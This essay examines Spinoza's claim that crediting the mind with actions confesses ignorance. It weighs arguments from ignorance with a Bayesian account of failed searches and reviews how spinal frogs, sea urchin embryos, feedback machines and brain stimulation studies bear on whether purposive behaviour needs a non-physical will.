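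Each physical answer in the exchange is informative. If the sea had been calm, we would have less reason to expect a wind. The last answer, God's will, would have fitted any outcome, including a miss. There is also less to explain than the questioner suggests. Suppose a loose stone falls into the streets of a large city once a week, and one time in a thousand somebody is underneath. A stone will then hit someone about once every twenty years without anyone aiming it. Each accident will have its own history of winds and invitations, and after each one people can ask how so much could have come together by chance.

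The Appendix then describes people who are amazed at how well the parts of the human body fit together. Because they do not know the causes, they conclude that a divine or supernatural art made the body, and they suspect of heresy anyone who looks for natural causes. Their wonder keeps them from looking for the cause themselves. In the note to Part 3, people make the same inference about the body's actions. They do not see how a body could produce an action, so they credit it to a mind. They also stop looking for the cause, in their case because they do not wonder at the action.

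The only evidence that the stone had a purpose is that it hit the man, whereas we have plenty of evidence that the walker in the kitchen wants a cup, since we can ask, or hold out another cup and watch. Spinoza agrees that people act for ends, and says in the same Appendix that they do everything for the sake of what is useful to them. The example of the stone therefore discredits purposes that people read into nature, but not the walker's. The dispute about the walker is over what sort of thing wanting a cup is.

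### Three claims in one sentence

When Spinoza says that people who credit the mind are confessing their ignorance, he runs together three claims:

- *Emptiness*: "the mind did it" does not explain the action.
- *Ignorance*: the speaker does not know what caused the action.
- *Bodily cause*: what caused the action was something in the body, or at any rate something physical.

The Latin makes the shift between them easy to miss. Spinoza writes that these people are ignorant of the *true* cause, but Elwes leaves out "true" in his translation. If the mind is not the true cause, then anyone who names the mind is ignorant of the true cause. But Spinoza and his opponents disagree about whether the mind is the true cause.

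"The mind did it" could be uninformative and still be true, so its emptiness as an explanation does not show that the cause is bodily. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. The answer is comic because it explains nothing, but opium does put people to sleep, and a critic who concluded that something else must be responsible would be wrong.

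Ignorance does not establish a bodily cause either, since an unknown cause might be bodily or might not. Steno knew as well as Spinoza how little anatomists understood about the brain, but he came to the opposite conclusion. Andrault describes an unfinished manuscript, probably from 1684, in which Steno considers how the nerves that carry sensations connect with the nerves that carry movement. The same sensation can produce different movements, as a single note in a score may set off the hands, the feet or the voice. Steno decided that neither a solid nor a fluid could link the two kinds of nerve so variably, and inferred that the link "cannot be extended", which for him meant that it was not a body.

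Andrault replies that this follows only if bodies can do nothing except pass on simple impacts. We can add that Steno's problem has an ordinary mechanical solution. Railway points are solid objects, yet they send identical trains down different lines depending on how someone has set them. If the link between the nerves can likewise be in different states, the same sensation can lead to different movements. So Steno was mistaken, but refuting him takes an idea about how bodies can work, not just a reminder of how little he knew about the brain.

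### What more Spinoza needs

To get from ignorance to a bodily cause, Spinoza needs premises that say what kinds of cause there can be. He has them, although they come from elsewhere in the *Ethics*. He holds that everything can in principle be understood, so that there is always an explanation to be found even if nobody has found it. Lin, in *Spinoza and the Mark of the Mental*, identifies two more: a cause and its effect must have something in common, and mind and body have nothing in common. Together they imply that a mind cannot cause a bodily movement. Since the movement must have some cause, and the only other candidates are bodily, the cause is bodily. (The proof of Proposition 2 itself reaches this result through the theory of attributes.)

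These premises change the role of the appeal to ignorance. Lin reads Descartes as thinking that a mind must fill the gap between what mechanisms can do and what intelligent action requires. Spinoza denies that this gap exists. He holds that every intelligent action, considered as a movement of the body, has a purely physical explanation, and that there seems to be a gap because our knowledge is primitive, or perhaps because our minds are limited. On this reading, our ignorance only has to explain why a bodily cause would be so hard to see, which it does well, and does not have to prove that the cause is bodily.

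The argument then depends on its premises, chiefly the premise that a cause must share something with its effect. Descartes held that mind and body are utterly different in nature, so he could hardly object to the claim that they have nothing in common. To resist the argument, he would have to deny the premise about causation. The first half of the note does not support Spinoza on that premise, since sleepwalkers and temples are evidence about how much bodies can do, not about what causation requires.

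Someone who doubts the premise could try to reach the same conclusion from experience, by tracing one action after another to its physical causes until little was left for a non-physical will to do. Spinoza's examples of sleepwalkers and skilled animals were a first attempt at this, but he could not say what happened in their bodies.

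## When not knowing a mechanism counts as evidence

John Locke named the argument from ignorance in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), where he described it as a way of winning a dispute by demanding that an opponent either accept a proof or produce a better one. Spinoza's opponents would be arguing this way if they told him that, because he could not explain how a body builds a temple, he must credit the mind with building it. Locke answered that a person who knows of no better account is not obliged to accept the one offered. He thought that failing to produce a better one might make the person readier to receive the truth, but that the truth itself has to come from proofs and from the nature of things.

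"Argument from ignorance" now usually means concluding that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. Logic textbooks class this as a fallacy, yet scientists regularly draw conclusions from searches that found nothing. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) compare believing in ghosts because nobody has disproved them, which is silly, with thinking a drug safe because nobody has found any side effects, which can be sensible.

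### What a failed search is worth

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, had already argued that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Their strength depends partly on how likely the search was to find something if it was there. Trials in which nobody falls ill are good evidence that a drug is safe if a toxic drug would almost certainly have made someone ill, but weak evidence if the trials were so short that even a toxic drug would probably have passed.

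Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Suppose people have looked for a bodily mechanism behind some purposive behaviour, such as conversation, and have not found one. Let *s* be the chance that the search so far would have found a mechanism had there been one. If there is no mechanism, the search was bound to fail, so its failure had a probability of 1. If there is a mechanism, the failure had a probability of 1 − *s*. The ratio of these two numbers is the factor by which the failure should change the odds:

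odds on "there is none" after the search = odds before the search × 1/(1 − *s*)

Physiologists in 1640 could dissect a brain, but they had never seen a nerve cell or recorded an electrical signal from one. Suppose they had a 2 per cent chance of finding the mechanism of conversation if there was one (*s* = 0.02). When they failed to find it, someone who had started with even odds that there was no mechanism should have multiplied those odds by 1/0.98, or about 1.02, which raises the probability from 50 per cent to about 50.5 per cent. After a thorough search, with *s* = 0.9, the same failure would multiply the odds by 10 and raise the probability to about 91 per cent. Both values of *s* are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. But any plausible value for 1640 is small, so the lack of a known mechanism gave Descartes's contemporaries almost no reason to think that there was none.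 Descartes also estimated how many arrangements a body could hold, but he did so in the same state of ignorance.

The calculation assumes that nobody reports a mechanism that isn't there. Hahn and colleagues' full version allows for such mistakes, so it would be better suited to a period when Descartes was explaining movement by animal spirits, which don't exist. If two independent searches each have an even chance of finding a mechanism that exists, and both fail, the odds against a mechanism quadruple. But a second anatomist who uses the same knife in the same way will probably miss whatever the first one missed, so the second failure adds very little evidence.

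Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, adds that the absence of evidence counts only if someone has looked for it. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, but only for a person who has checked the snow. Even then, it is not evidence if a friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, since the snow would be smooth either way. Anatomists who worked on dead brains had a similar problem, because the electrical activity they needed to observe had stopped.

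People can search for a non-physical will too. The philosophers Montero and Papineau discuss the argument that physiologists have so far found no mental causes distinct from physical ones, so it is reasonable, though not infallible, to infer that there are none. The strength of this evidence also depends on *s*. Physiologists would probably have noticed by now if a will regularly made nerve cells fire without enough physical input, but they could easily have missed tiny changes in a few cells among billions. Believers in a non-physical will therefore need to say what it does to the nerves before anyone can judge how strongly the failure to detect it counts against its existence.

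### The same test applied to Spinoza

Spinoza observed that nobody had found the limits of what a body can do. If he had concluded from this alone that a body can build a temple unaided by a mind, he would have made the same mistake as someone who believes in ghosts because nobody has disproved them.

Hahn and colleagues show that even this form of argument is sometimes good. Suppose you ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and she answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. If everyone has replied to the invitation, you can conclude that Smith is coming, but if nobody has replied yet, you learn nothing. The researchers also asked 72 students to rate several forms of argument, including some about a library catalogue. The students found it more convincing to infer that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as absent (6.2 out of 10) than to infer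 that a book was absent because the catalogue did not list it as on the shelf (4.0). Such ratings measure what persuades people, not necessarily what should, but the students' judgement seems sensible here.

Anatomists in 1677 knew too little to prove that a body could not build a temple on its own, even if that was true. The lack of such a proof was therefore weak evidence for Spinoza, about as weak as the lack of a known mechanism was for his opponents.

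Noorloos (2022), in *Mind-Body Parallelism and Spinoza's Philosophy of Mind*, reads the remark about the body as a research programme rather than a proof. On this reading, Spinoza is attacking people who rule out a physical explanation of complex behaviour before anyone has looked properly. Ignorance is a good reason not to rule something out. Noorloos adds that accepting interactionism would be a mistake for the same reason, but that claim is less certain. Interactionists who claim to *know* that a non-physical mind moves the body must rule out a sufficient physical cause. Those who merely think it more likely don't have to, although they still need some evidence for it.

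### Cheques drawn on the future

In *The New Promissory Materialism*, a section of *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), which he wrote with the neurophysiologist John Eccles, the philosopher Karl Popper accused some materialists of relying on promises of future discoveries. They conceded that materialism was not yet tenable but predicted that brain research would vindicate it. They expected people to gradually stop talking about thoughts and purposes and talk about brain processes instead, just as people had stopped blaming witches for misfortunes.

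Popper called this prophecy baseless because its supporters had not surveyed recent brain research and ignored researchers such as Wilder Penfield, who began as a materialist and ended as a dualist. He imagined a physicalist replying that later theories have often corrected what people took to be observed facts, and might one day correct reports of experience. Popper agreed that this could happen, but said the physicalist was offering "a cheque drawn against his future prospects" and that the same reasoning would cast doubt on cats and elephants.

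A version of Popper's complaint applies to Spinoza, because he held that every bodily action has a bodily cause even though he could not give one for building a temple. But he thought that decisions were real, and he never predicted that people would stop talking about them.

His defenders can reply that he only shifts the burden of proof. His opponents say that no body could build a temple, and he asks them how they know. This reply works for the first half of his note, where he needs only to show that they have not made their case. It doesn't work for his own claim that the cause is bodily, which needs separate support. Hahn and colleagues are also suspicious of talk about burdens of proof. They argue that accusing the believer in ghosts of illegitimately shifting the burden only labels the argument as weak, and doesn't explain why the lack of a disproof is poor evidence in that case. Their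 explanation is that nobody has a test that would detect ghosts and that ghosts were improbable to begin with.

Spinoza has some basis for expecting purposive behaviour to have a physical explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among his guiding commitments the principle that physical events have physical explanations. But interactionists reject this principle, so he can't use it against them without defending it first.

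### Arguing from past successes

Materialists can answer Popper by pointing to results. In outline, their argument is:

1. Physiologists have found bodily mechanisms for many behaviours that people once credited to a directing mind.
2. A kind of explanation that has succeeded in a wide range of cases will probably succeed in similar ones.
3. The purposive behaviours that remain unexplained are similar to those cases.
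4. So they probably have bodily mechanisms too.

The argument from past success in finding mechanisms rests on what people have found out, and it can be strong. In the Bayesian calculation, past successes belong in the starting odds. Suppose they justify odds of 19:1 that the next behaviour has a mechanism. If a search with a 90 per cent chance of finding any existing mechanism (*s* = 0.9) then fails, the odds that there is none rise from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of about 34 per cent. The same failure would nearly convince someone who started with even odds, but someone impressed by the record could still expect a mechanism.

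But the list of successes is a biased sample, because a behaviour joins it only when someone finds its mechanism. Imagine a hundred behaviours, of which seventy have mechanisms and thirty depend on a non-physical will. If physiologists have explained forty of the seventy, they can point to forty successes and no failures. They could point to the same record if all hundred had mechanisms. To learn more from the record, we would need to know how many behaviours remain unexplained and how hard people have worked on them.

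Cases that opponents of materialism chose in advance are better evidence. If they declare that no body could do a certain thing, and someone later discovers how a body does it, they cannot say that materialists picked an easy example. Descartes's tests of conversation and action have this advantage. Such cases also count directly against the feeling that an action is beyond any body, because they show that the feeling can be mistaken. We cannot infer from them how often it is mistaken, since it would be hard to confirm the cases in which it was right.

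The other weak point is step 3. Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so the behaviours that remain are probably harder than the ones already explained. A locksmith's success with twenty front doors is strong evidence that he can open another, but much weaker evidence that he can open a bank vault. The past successes are relevant to conversation if it differs from a sheep's swerve only in needing more parts and more stored information, but not if, as Descartes thought, reason differs in kind from anything an arrangement of organs could do. Materialists could strengthen step 3 by finding mechanisms for behaviours of intermediate difficulty, which would make it harder to say where the difference in kind begins.

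### Churchland's charge and Chalmers's reply

In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, Patricia Churchland (1996) attacks arguments from present bafflement about the "hard problem", David Chalmers's name for the problem of explaining why brain activity comes with conscious experience. She thinks many people reason from "science understands little about this" to "science can never explain it", and she replies that the conclusion does not follow, "not even a little bit". As an example, she describes hearing an odd rapping in the woods one night. She did not know what made it, but that was no reason to suspect something otherworldly, since it might have been a raccoon gnawing on the compost bin.

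She argues that adding "I cannot imagine how anyone could explain it" does not help, because this reports a fact about the speaker. Her high-school biology teacher could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules, and concluded that biology and chemistry could never explain life. People are also bad at guessing which problems are hard. Astronomers once thought it almost hopeless to find out what stars are made of, since nobody could fetch a sample, but starlight turned out to reveal their composition. They expected more data to resolve a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but it took Einstein's revolution in physics to explain it.

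"Not even a little bit" is an exaggeration, because by the Bayesian calculation even a poor search that fails is slight evidence. Churchland in effect allows for this when she says that our position would be different if neuroscience had got as far with the brain as molecular biology had with heredity. This implies that she thought *s* was low in 1996. The example of Mercury also counts against overconfident materialists. Astronomers who expected an ordinary solution were wrong, so people who don't understand a problem should not be sure that its solution will be of a familiar kind.

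In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers replied that his argument depends on what physical theories can express, not on "we don't know" or "I can't imagine". Physical theories describe structures and how they change over time, he argues, and from such descriptions we can derive only further facts about structure and function. Those facts are enough to explain life, because what needs explaining there is how organisms reproduce, adapt and maintain themselves. But they don't explain experience, because we could know how the brain performs every function and still ask why experience accompanies it. Chalmers adds that we can consistently conceive of a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness, though not of one without life.

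Chalmers's argument that a world physically identical to ours could lack consciousness rests on what we can conceive, not on a missing mechanism. The same is true of Descartes's argument in Part IV of the *Discourse* that he could suppose he had no body. Filling in the physiology would not by itself refute either of them. Churchland objects that saying we can conceive something does not establish that it is possible. She borrows an example from the biologist Francis Crick, in which someone claims to imagine a gas that stays cold although its molecules are moving very fast. Chalmers would answer that anyone who understood the physics would see that such a gas must expand metals and start fires as hot things do. They then disagree over whether a world without consciousness would still seem conceivable to someone who understood the brain completely. Nobody can yet check, so ignorance may still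 affect what people find conceivable, even though it is not a premise of the argument.

Chalmers's argument does not support a non-physical will. In the world he describes, people's bodies move exactly as ours do, and someone still walks round the chair to fetch the cup. He also distinguishes experience from problems such as sensorimotor integration, the use of information from the senses to control action. Churchland had pointed out that nobody understood this well either. For example, a person's signature stays recognisable whether they write it with a hand, a foot or the mouth, and neuroscientists could not explain how the nervous system does this with such different muscles. Chalmers agreed that the mechanism was largely unknown, but held that finding it and explaining how it works would explain sensorimotor integration. By his standard, explaining the mechanism that steers a walker round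 a chair would completely explain the steering.

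## Purposive behaviour later explained without a directing mind

Materialists who argue from past successes need examples, preferably ones their opponents thought could not be explained physically. Serious scientists who studied brainless frogs or divided sea urchin embryos became convinced that a soul or vital agent was at work. Physiologists and embryologists have since explained much of what they saw in terms of cells and signals. Engineers have also built machines that pursue a target without a soul or vital agent. Electrical stimulation of the human brain is harder to interpret, because it bears on decisions themselves.

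### The frog that changed feet

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published an experiment that students were still repeating more than half a century later. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter destroys the frog's brain, hangs the animal from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid off with one foot. The experimenter rinses the skin, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and applies the acid again. The frog then typically wipes with the other foot, or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

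The English physiologist Marshall Hall had already explained simple wiping as a reflex, in which a signal passes from the skin through the spinal cord to the muscles without involving the will. The change of feet was harder to explain this way, because the frog reached the same outcome by new means, as Romeo does when he climbs the wall. Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord has a consciousness of its own. According to Huxley, in *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870), he argued that a kitten with a divided spinal cord has two souls, one that cries and bites in the front half and another that feels and wills in the back half.

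Pflüger thought these souls were functions of the cord's grey matter, so he was not defending a non-physical will. But Thomas Huxley saw that the experiments raised a problem for anyone who did believe in one. If someone cuts a frog in two just behind most of its brain and sends the head and the trunk a hundred miles in opposite directions, each half will still act purposively. If only one half has the soul, matter can act purposively without a soul. If both have it, the soul must divide, stretch over two hundred miles or act in two places that far apart, and Huxley could not see how such a soul would differ from matter. A dualist might answer that a soul with no location does not stretch when the body travels. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain why a frog's trunk should have a soul and a clock should not.

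The philosopher Rudolf Lotze offered a bodily explanation. He suggested that the frog's nervous system had learned these movements while the brain was still there, and that the spinal cord was repeating them. But brainless frogs also cope with situations they can hardly have met before. If the experimenter holds one leg out at a right angle to the body and puts acid on it, the frog slowly raises the other leg into the same position and wipes. Huxley called this "an entirely new case". Replaying old movements cannot explain it. Lotze's idea might still work if the cord contains something more general, as a child who has learned to multiply can multiply numbers it has never seen, but nobody at the time could say what that would be.

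The results also depended on how much of the brain was missing. A frog that had lost only its cerebral hemispheres hopped round a barrier when the experimenter irritated its hind legs, and found another route when the barrier was moved. A frog with no brain could not even turn over from its back. But in 1871 William Rutherford reported that the change of feet needs only the spinal cord. Klein observes that such disputes ended fairly easily once experimenters said exactly what they had cut, whereas no experiment settled whether the cord was conscious.

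### Huxley's automata and James's answer

In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), Huxley compared the frog with a man whose spinal cord has been severed in the middle of the back. If someone tickles the man's feet, his legs draw up vigorously, although he feels nothing and cannot move them himself. Huxley inferred that the frog's cord probably has no consciousness either. He admitted that no one could logically refute the view that the lower part of the man's cord had a separate consciousness but no means of reporting it.

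Even in an intact frog, he saw no evidence that consciousness causes movement, and he thought the same was true of people. He wrote that the feeling of willing is a symbol of the brain state that causes the act, and that "we are conscious automata". But a frog's ability to wipe off acid without consciousness, using only its spinal cord, does not show that a brain can plan a journey without consciousness.

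George Henry Lewes, Pflüger's chief ally in England, had argued in the opposite direction from Huxley. He argued that we credit intact animals, which act purposively, with feeling and will, so we should credit the headless ones with them too. James, in *Are We Automata?* (1879), remarked that such arguments could "mutually eat each other up to all eternity". He was right about consciousness, but physiologists could investigate whether the wiping has a bodily mechanism without first deciding between Huxley and Lewes.

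James thought he had better evidence that consciousness does something. He argued that a large brain can respond to very slight differences in a situation, but that this makes it unstable, so left to itself it would act rather like thrown dice. Consciousness could load the dice by strengthening some nerve processes and inhibiting others. He pointed out that consciousness is most intense when we hesitate and faintest in habitual actions, where there is least for it to do. He also noted that pleasures generally go with beneficial things and pains with harmful ones. If feelings had no effects, he argued, burns might just as well feel pleasant, because natural selection could not have produced this match.

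The argument about pleasure and pain is a serious objection to Huxley. It does not favour a non-physical will, however, because a materialist can say that pleasure is a brain state and therefore has effects.

James also appealed to recovery from brain damage. A machine with a bent pivot goes on working wrongly, he said, because it "knows nothing of wrong or right". An animal that has lost part of its brain behaves strangely at first and then more normally from day to day, as if something were noticing the errors and correcting them. In a footnote he warned against pressing this argument too far, because recovery might turn out to have a physiological explanation. He was less cautious when he discussed reasoning. He could not think of a mechanical basis for the mind's ability to pick out the one detail that matters, and he wrote that if consciousness does the focusing, "the case need no longer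 perplex us". But he did not explain how consciousness does this, so the case should be just as perplexing as before.

### What the spinal cord does

A century after James wrote, the Soviet researchers Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman published *The Spinal Frog Takes into Account the Scheme of Its Body During the Wiping Reflex* (1980). They irritated the skin of a frog's foreleg and found that the aim of the hind foot depended on where the foreleg was. Because the foreleg can move, a signal from its skin is not enough to direct the foot. The spinal cord must combine that signal with others about the foreleg's position.

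Giszter, McIntyre and Bizzi (1989), in *Kinematic strategies and sensorimotor transformations in the wiping movements of frogs*, recorded the movements in detail and found that frogs with and without brains wiped their backs in essentially the same way. The leg bent, placed the foot near the irritant, sometimes paused to aim, and then whisked. The foot's position along the length of the body varied almost linearly with the irritant's position, and so did the joint angles.

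Unlike Lotze's explanation, a rule like this can cover positions that the frog has never encountered, so the cord does not need a stored movement for each one. Descartes made a similar mistake when he supposed that a machine needs a separate arrangement for every action.

Other experiments suggest how the cord produces the forces. Researchers electrically stimulated points in the frog's spinal cord and measured the force at the ankle with the leg in different positions. This gave each point a *force field*, a map of how hard and in which direction the leg pushes from each position. Giszter (2015) reports in *Spinal primitives and intra-spinal micro-stimulation (ISMS) based prostheses* that only a few kinds of field turned up, each produced by a group of muscles that contract in fixed proportions. When the researchers stimulated two points at once, the fields added together in 80 to 85 per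 cent of tests. In the rest, one field prevailed over the other.

Suppose one group of muscles pushes the foot forwards with 3 units of force and another pushes it sideways with 4. Together they push it diagonally with 5 units, since 3² + 4² = 5². By varying the strength and timing of a few such pushes, the spinal cord can produce many movements. Giszter and colleagues built a computer model of the frog's leg on this principle, with feedback from the muscles, and it reproduced the path of the wipe quite accurately.

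This also explains how a brainless frog gets round an obstacle. Kargo and Giszter (2000), in *Rapid Correction of Aimed Movements by Summation of Force-Field Primitives*, put obstacles in the path of a wiping hind leg. When the leg hit one, signals from the skin set off another force field, which added to those already driving the wipe and carried the leg round. The size of the correction depended on how hard the leg hit and at what stage of the wipe, but its duration stayed the same. We could describe this in terms of purpose and say that the frog went round the obstacle to reach the acid, much as the walker goes round the chair. But for the frog we can also explain how the detour happens, without supposing that anything surveys the alternatives and chooses between them.

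The explanation has gaps. The force-field experiments do not trace how a frog switches to its other leg, which is different from getting one leg round an obstacle. Huxley noted that a frog whose leg someone is holding uses the other one only "by and by". The acid may keep irritating the skin until the excitation spreads across the cord, which would explain the delay, but this is conjecture. Researchers also disagree about what the nervous system controls. Feldman proposed that it sets a balance point for the muscles and lets the limb settle there. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* argues against his theory on the grounds that spinal circuits produce organised stepping rhythms even when cut off from the brain and from signals in the limbs, so the timing of a movement cannot just be a by-product of a limb settling into place.

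Lotze may have been right that the cord can retain training. RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* describes a 2024 study in which the spinal cords of mice learned, without the brain's help, to keep a hind leg in a position that avoided a stimulus. The next day the legs reached that position faster. When the researchers silenced one group of neurons, the effect of the learning disappeared, and when they excited the same group, recall was 80 per cent faster.

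### Half an embryo, a whole larva

In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one of the two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other grew into half an embryo, as we would expect if each cell contained the machinery for its own side of the body. But when the German biologist Hans Driesch separated the cells of two-cell sea urchin embryos by shaking them in 1891, the cells grew into small but complete larvae. Single cells from the four-cell stage could do the same. Normal larvae still developed when he squashed embryos between glass plates, which displaced the nuclei. An embryo tends towards a particular outcome and adjusts when circumstances change, although this isn't behaviour in the everyday sense.

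Driesch interpreted this in *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908). He argued that a machine is a particular arrangement of different parts, and that if you remove half of them or shuffle them, you no longer have the same machine. Yet many different pieces of a young embryo can each produce the whole animal, so he concluded that whatever controls development cannot be a machine. He called the controlling factor *entelechy*, a word from Aristotle, and held that it does not exist in space. He thought it could not create energy but could hold back or release chemical reactions that were already possible.

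Driesch's argument is better than an appeal to ignorance, because he gave a reason why there could be no mechanism rather than merely saying that nobody had found one. His reason was wrong. A machine can consist of parts that each contain the full instructions and use signals from the other parts to determine which to follow.

In 1969 the biologist Lewis Wolpert described a simple scheme of this kind. For example, in a row of 30 cells, the concentration of a chemical might fall evenly from 100 at one end to 0 at the other. A cell turns blue if its concentration is above 67, white if it is between 33 and 67, and red if it is lower, so the row becomes a French flag with ten cells of each colour. If the row is cut in half before the cells change colour, and the remaining 15 cells restore the concentrations of 100 and 0 at their ends, the same rule produces a smaller flag with five cells of each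 colour. Each cell follows this fixed rule without containing a picture of the flag.

Real sea urchins are more complicated, but embryologists have identified many of the signals. The first two divisions quarter the egg from top to bottom, like an apple, so each of the first four cells inherits material from both ends. A protein called Nodal marks the side on which the mouth will form. Cells that release Nodal stimulate their neighbours to make more of it, but also release an inhibitor that travels further and stops distant cells from doing the same. An isolated cell's descendants can therefore establish a mouth side of their own.

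The mechanism also explains why some parts of an embryo fail to form a whole larva. The third division cuts the embryo into top and bottom halves. If an experimenter separates them then, the top half generally forms a hollow ball of cells with no gut, because it lacks material and signals from the bottom. In the 1930s the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius added four small cells from the bottom of another embryo to a top half, and a nearly normal larva developed. Once we know which materials are needed and what they do, it adds nothing to the explanation to say, as Driesch could have, that the entelechy needs them. The main remaining difficulty is explaining how embryos of different sizes keep the same proportions. In Wolpert's scheme the concentrations have to fall more steeply in a shorter row, and embryologists are still working out how real embryos achieve this.

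### Machines that correct themselves

Engineers know what they put into a machine, so a machine that pursues a target is good evidence that such pursuit does not require a hidden agent. These machines usually work by *negative feedback*, in which the machine measures how far it is from the target and acts to reduce the difference.

An automatic pilot is steering a boat that is 10 degrees off course. The device measures the heading, subtracts it from the course the sailor has set, turns the rudder enough to halve the error, and measures again. The error falls from 10 degrees to 5 and then to 2.5. If a gust then pushes the boat another 8 degrees the same way, the error rises to 10.5 degrees, and the next two corrections reduce it to 5.25 and about 2.6, without the device needing any information about gusts. A device that replayed a fixed series of rudder movements would leave the extra 8 degrees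 uncorrected.

The feedback is "negative" because the correction opposes the error. The correction can be too strong. If it is always two and a half times the error, an error of 10 degrees to the right becomes 15 degrees to the left, then 22.5 to the right, and the boat swings wider each time. In a 1943 paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow compared this fault with a symptom of damage to the cerebellum. When a patient with this damage lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum regulates feedback in purposeful movement.

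They had defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed towards a goal, and they reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They added that some teleological behaviour involves prediction. For example, a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby went further and built a machine that could change its own way of correcting errors. His *homeostat*, which he described in *Design for a Brain* (1952), had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position affected the currents in all the units. Each unit also had a switch with 25 settings, which Ashby had fixed using random numbers. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, the switch in its unit moved to another setting, and kept moving until the magnets settled. The four switches allowed 390,625 (25⁴) combinations.

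Ashby could reverse one of the homeostat's connections, so that a current that had steadied a magnet now pushed it further away. The homeostat would then go through new settings until it was stable again, which is very close to what James thought a damaged machine could not do. Like James's machine, the homeostat "knows nothing of wrong or right", but it changes its settings when a magnet crosses a set limit.

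This doesn't show that injured brains recover in the same way. Blind trial and error also takes far too long in larger systems. If each part has an even chance of settling and all must settle on the same trial, four parts need about 16 trials on average, but a hundred need about 10³⁰. Ashby recognised this problem and argued that a large system could adapt in reasonable time if its parts could settle separately.

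The definition worried philosophers more. In 1950 the American philosopher Richard Taylor objected that it is far too broad, because an observer can interpret almost any change as heading for some final condition. A stone rolling down a hill, for example, ends up in a definite relation to the valley floor. He also objected that people pursue things that do not exist. An explorer looking for the fountain of youth has a purpose but can never be in any relation to the fountain.

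Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same volume of *Philosophy of Science* that purposefulness is a matter of degree and that scientists have to recognise it from the act itself, not from speculation about what is inside the thing that acts. They gave the example of a car following a man down a road, apparently to run him over, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a driver or a mechanism was steering.

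The example is good, but Taylor still has a point. We can exclude the rolling stone by requiring feedback, but then we have to know something about how the thing works, and behaviour alone may not tell us. The best answer to the problem of goals that do not exist is to look inside the machine. A thermostat set to 30 degrees in a house that never gets above 20 will keep the heating on all winter. The house is never at 30 degrees, but the setting exists and controls the heating. In the same way, a walker can want a cup although the cupboard is empty. This answer keeps the idea of a goal but no longer defines it by a relation to an outside object.

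### Electrodes and decisions

Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, operated on people with epilepsy while they were awake and stimulated the surface of their brains to find out which tissue to spare. His 1963 review with Phanor Perot covered 1,132 patients. The current could move a hand, force out a cry or bring back a vivid scene. But Penfield reported that when he made a patient's hand move, the patient would say, "I didn't do that. You did." In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975) he wrote that there was nowhere in the cerebral cortex where stimulation would cause a patient "to believe or to decide". He took this as a reason to think that the mind is distinct from the brain.

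Penfield's failure to evoke a decision in more than a thousand patients is weak evidence that the will is non-physical, because his electrodes could easily have failed even if the brain produces decisions. An electrode makes large numbers of neighbouring cells fire together, so it would almost certainly not evoke a decision that depends on a particular pattern of activity across several regions. Penfield's electrodes did not make anyone utter a sentence either, but only interrupted speech or produced a long vowel. Yet nobody concludes that speech is independent of the brain, since strokes can destroy it.

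Itzhak Fried and colleagues (1991) studied 13 patients with electrodes over the supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain that helps prepare movements. During electrical stimulation, some patients reported an "urge" to move a particular part of the body, or a feeling that it was about to move. A stronger current at the same place often produced the movement.

Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. When they stimulated parietal areas, towards the back of the brain, patients said they wanted to move an arm or a foot, or to lick their lips. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved or spoken, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. When the surgeons stimulated an area further forward, a limb or the mouth did move, but the patients denied that it had moved.

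These patients seem to contradict half of Penfield's claim, because electricity made them believe something. A follower of Descartes could say that the current only produced a sensation of moving, and that the mind then assented to it in the usual way. Spinoza would say that the idea of having moved was already the belief. The experiment cannot show which view is right, but nothing in the patients' reports suggests a separate act of assent.

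Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2013) evoked something more like resolve by stimulating the anterior midcingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, in two patients with epilepsy. Both said that they felt a challenge coming and were determined to get through it. One compared the feeling to driving towards a storm and having to keep going. Neither patient reported such feelings when the researchers only pretended to switch on the current. Two patients are a very small sample, though their reports were very similar.

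None of these three studies evoked a decision. A decision settles what a person will do, usually for reasons. Someone at a concert may have a strong urge to cough but decide not to, because it would spoil the music. Fried's patients felt an urge to move but had no reason to, and Parvizi's were determined to overcome a challenge they could not identify. The studies therefore do not refute Penfield's observation about decisions.

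An interactionist can accept all of these findings. An electrical current might produce an urge as the sight of a chair produces the idea of a chair, and the mind could still decide what to do about it. Even a decision evoked by the current might be the mind's response to it. But the interactionist can no longer treat the feeling of wanting to move, or of being determined to carry on, as a sign that something non-physical has begun to act, because a current of a few milliamps can produce the same feeling.

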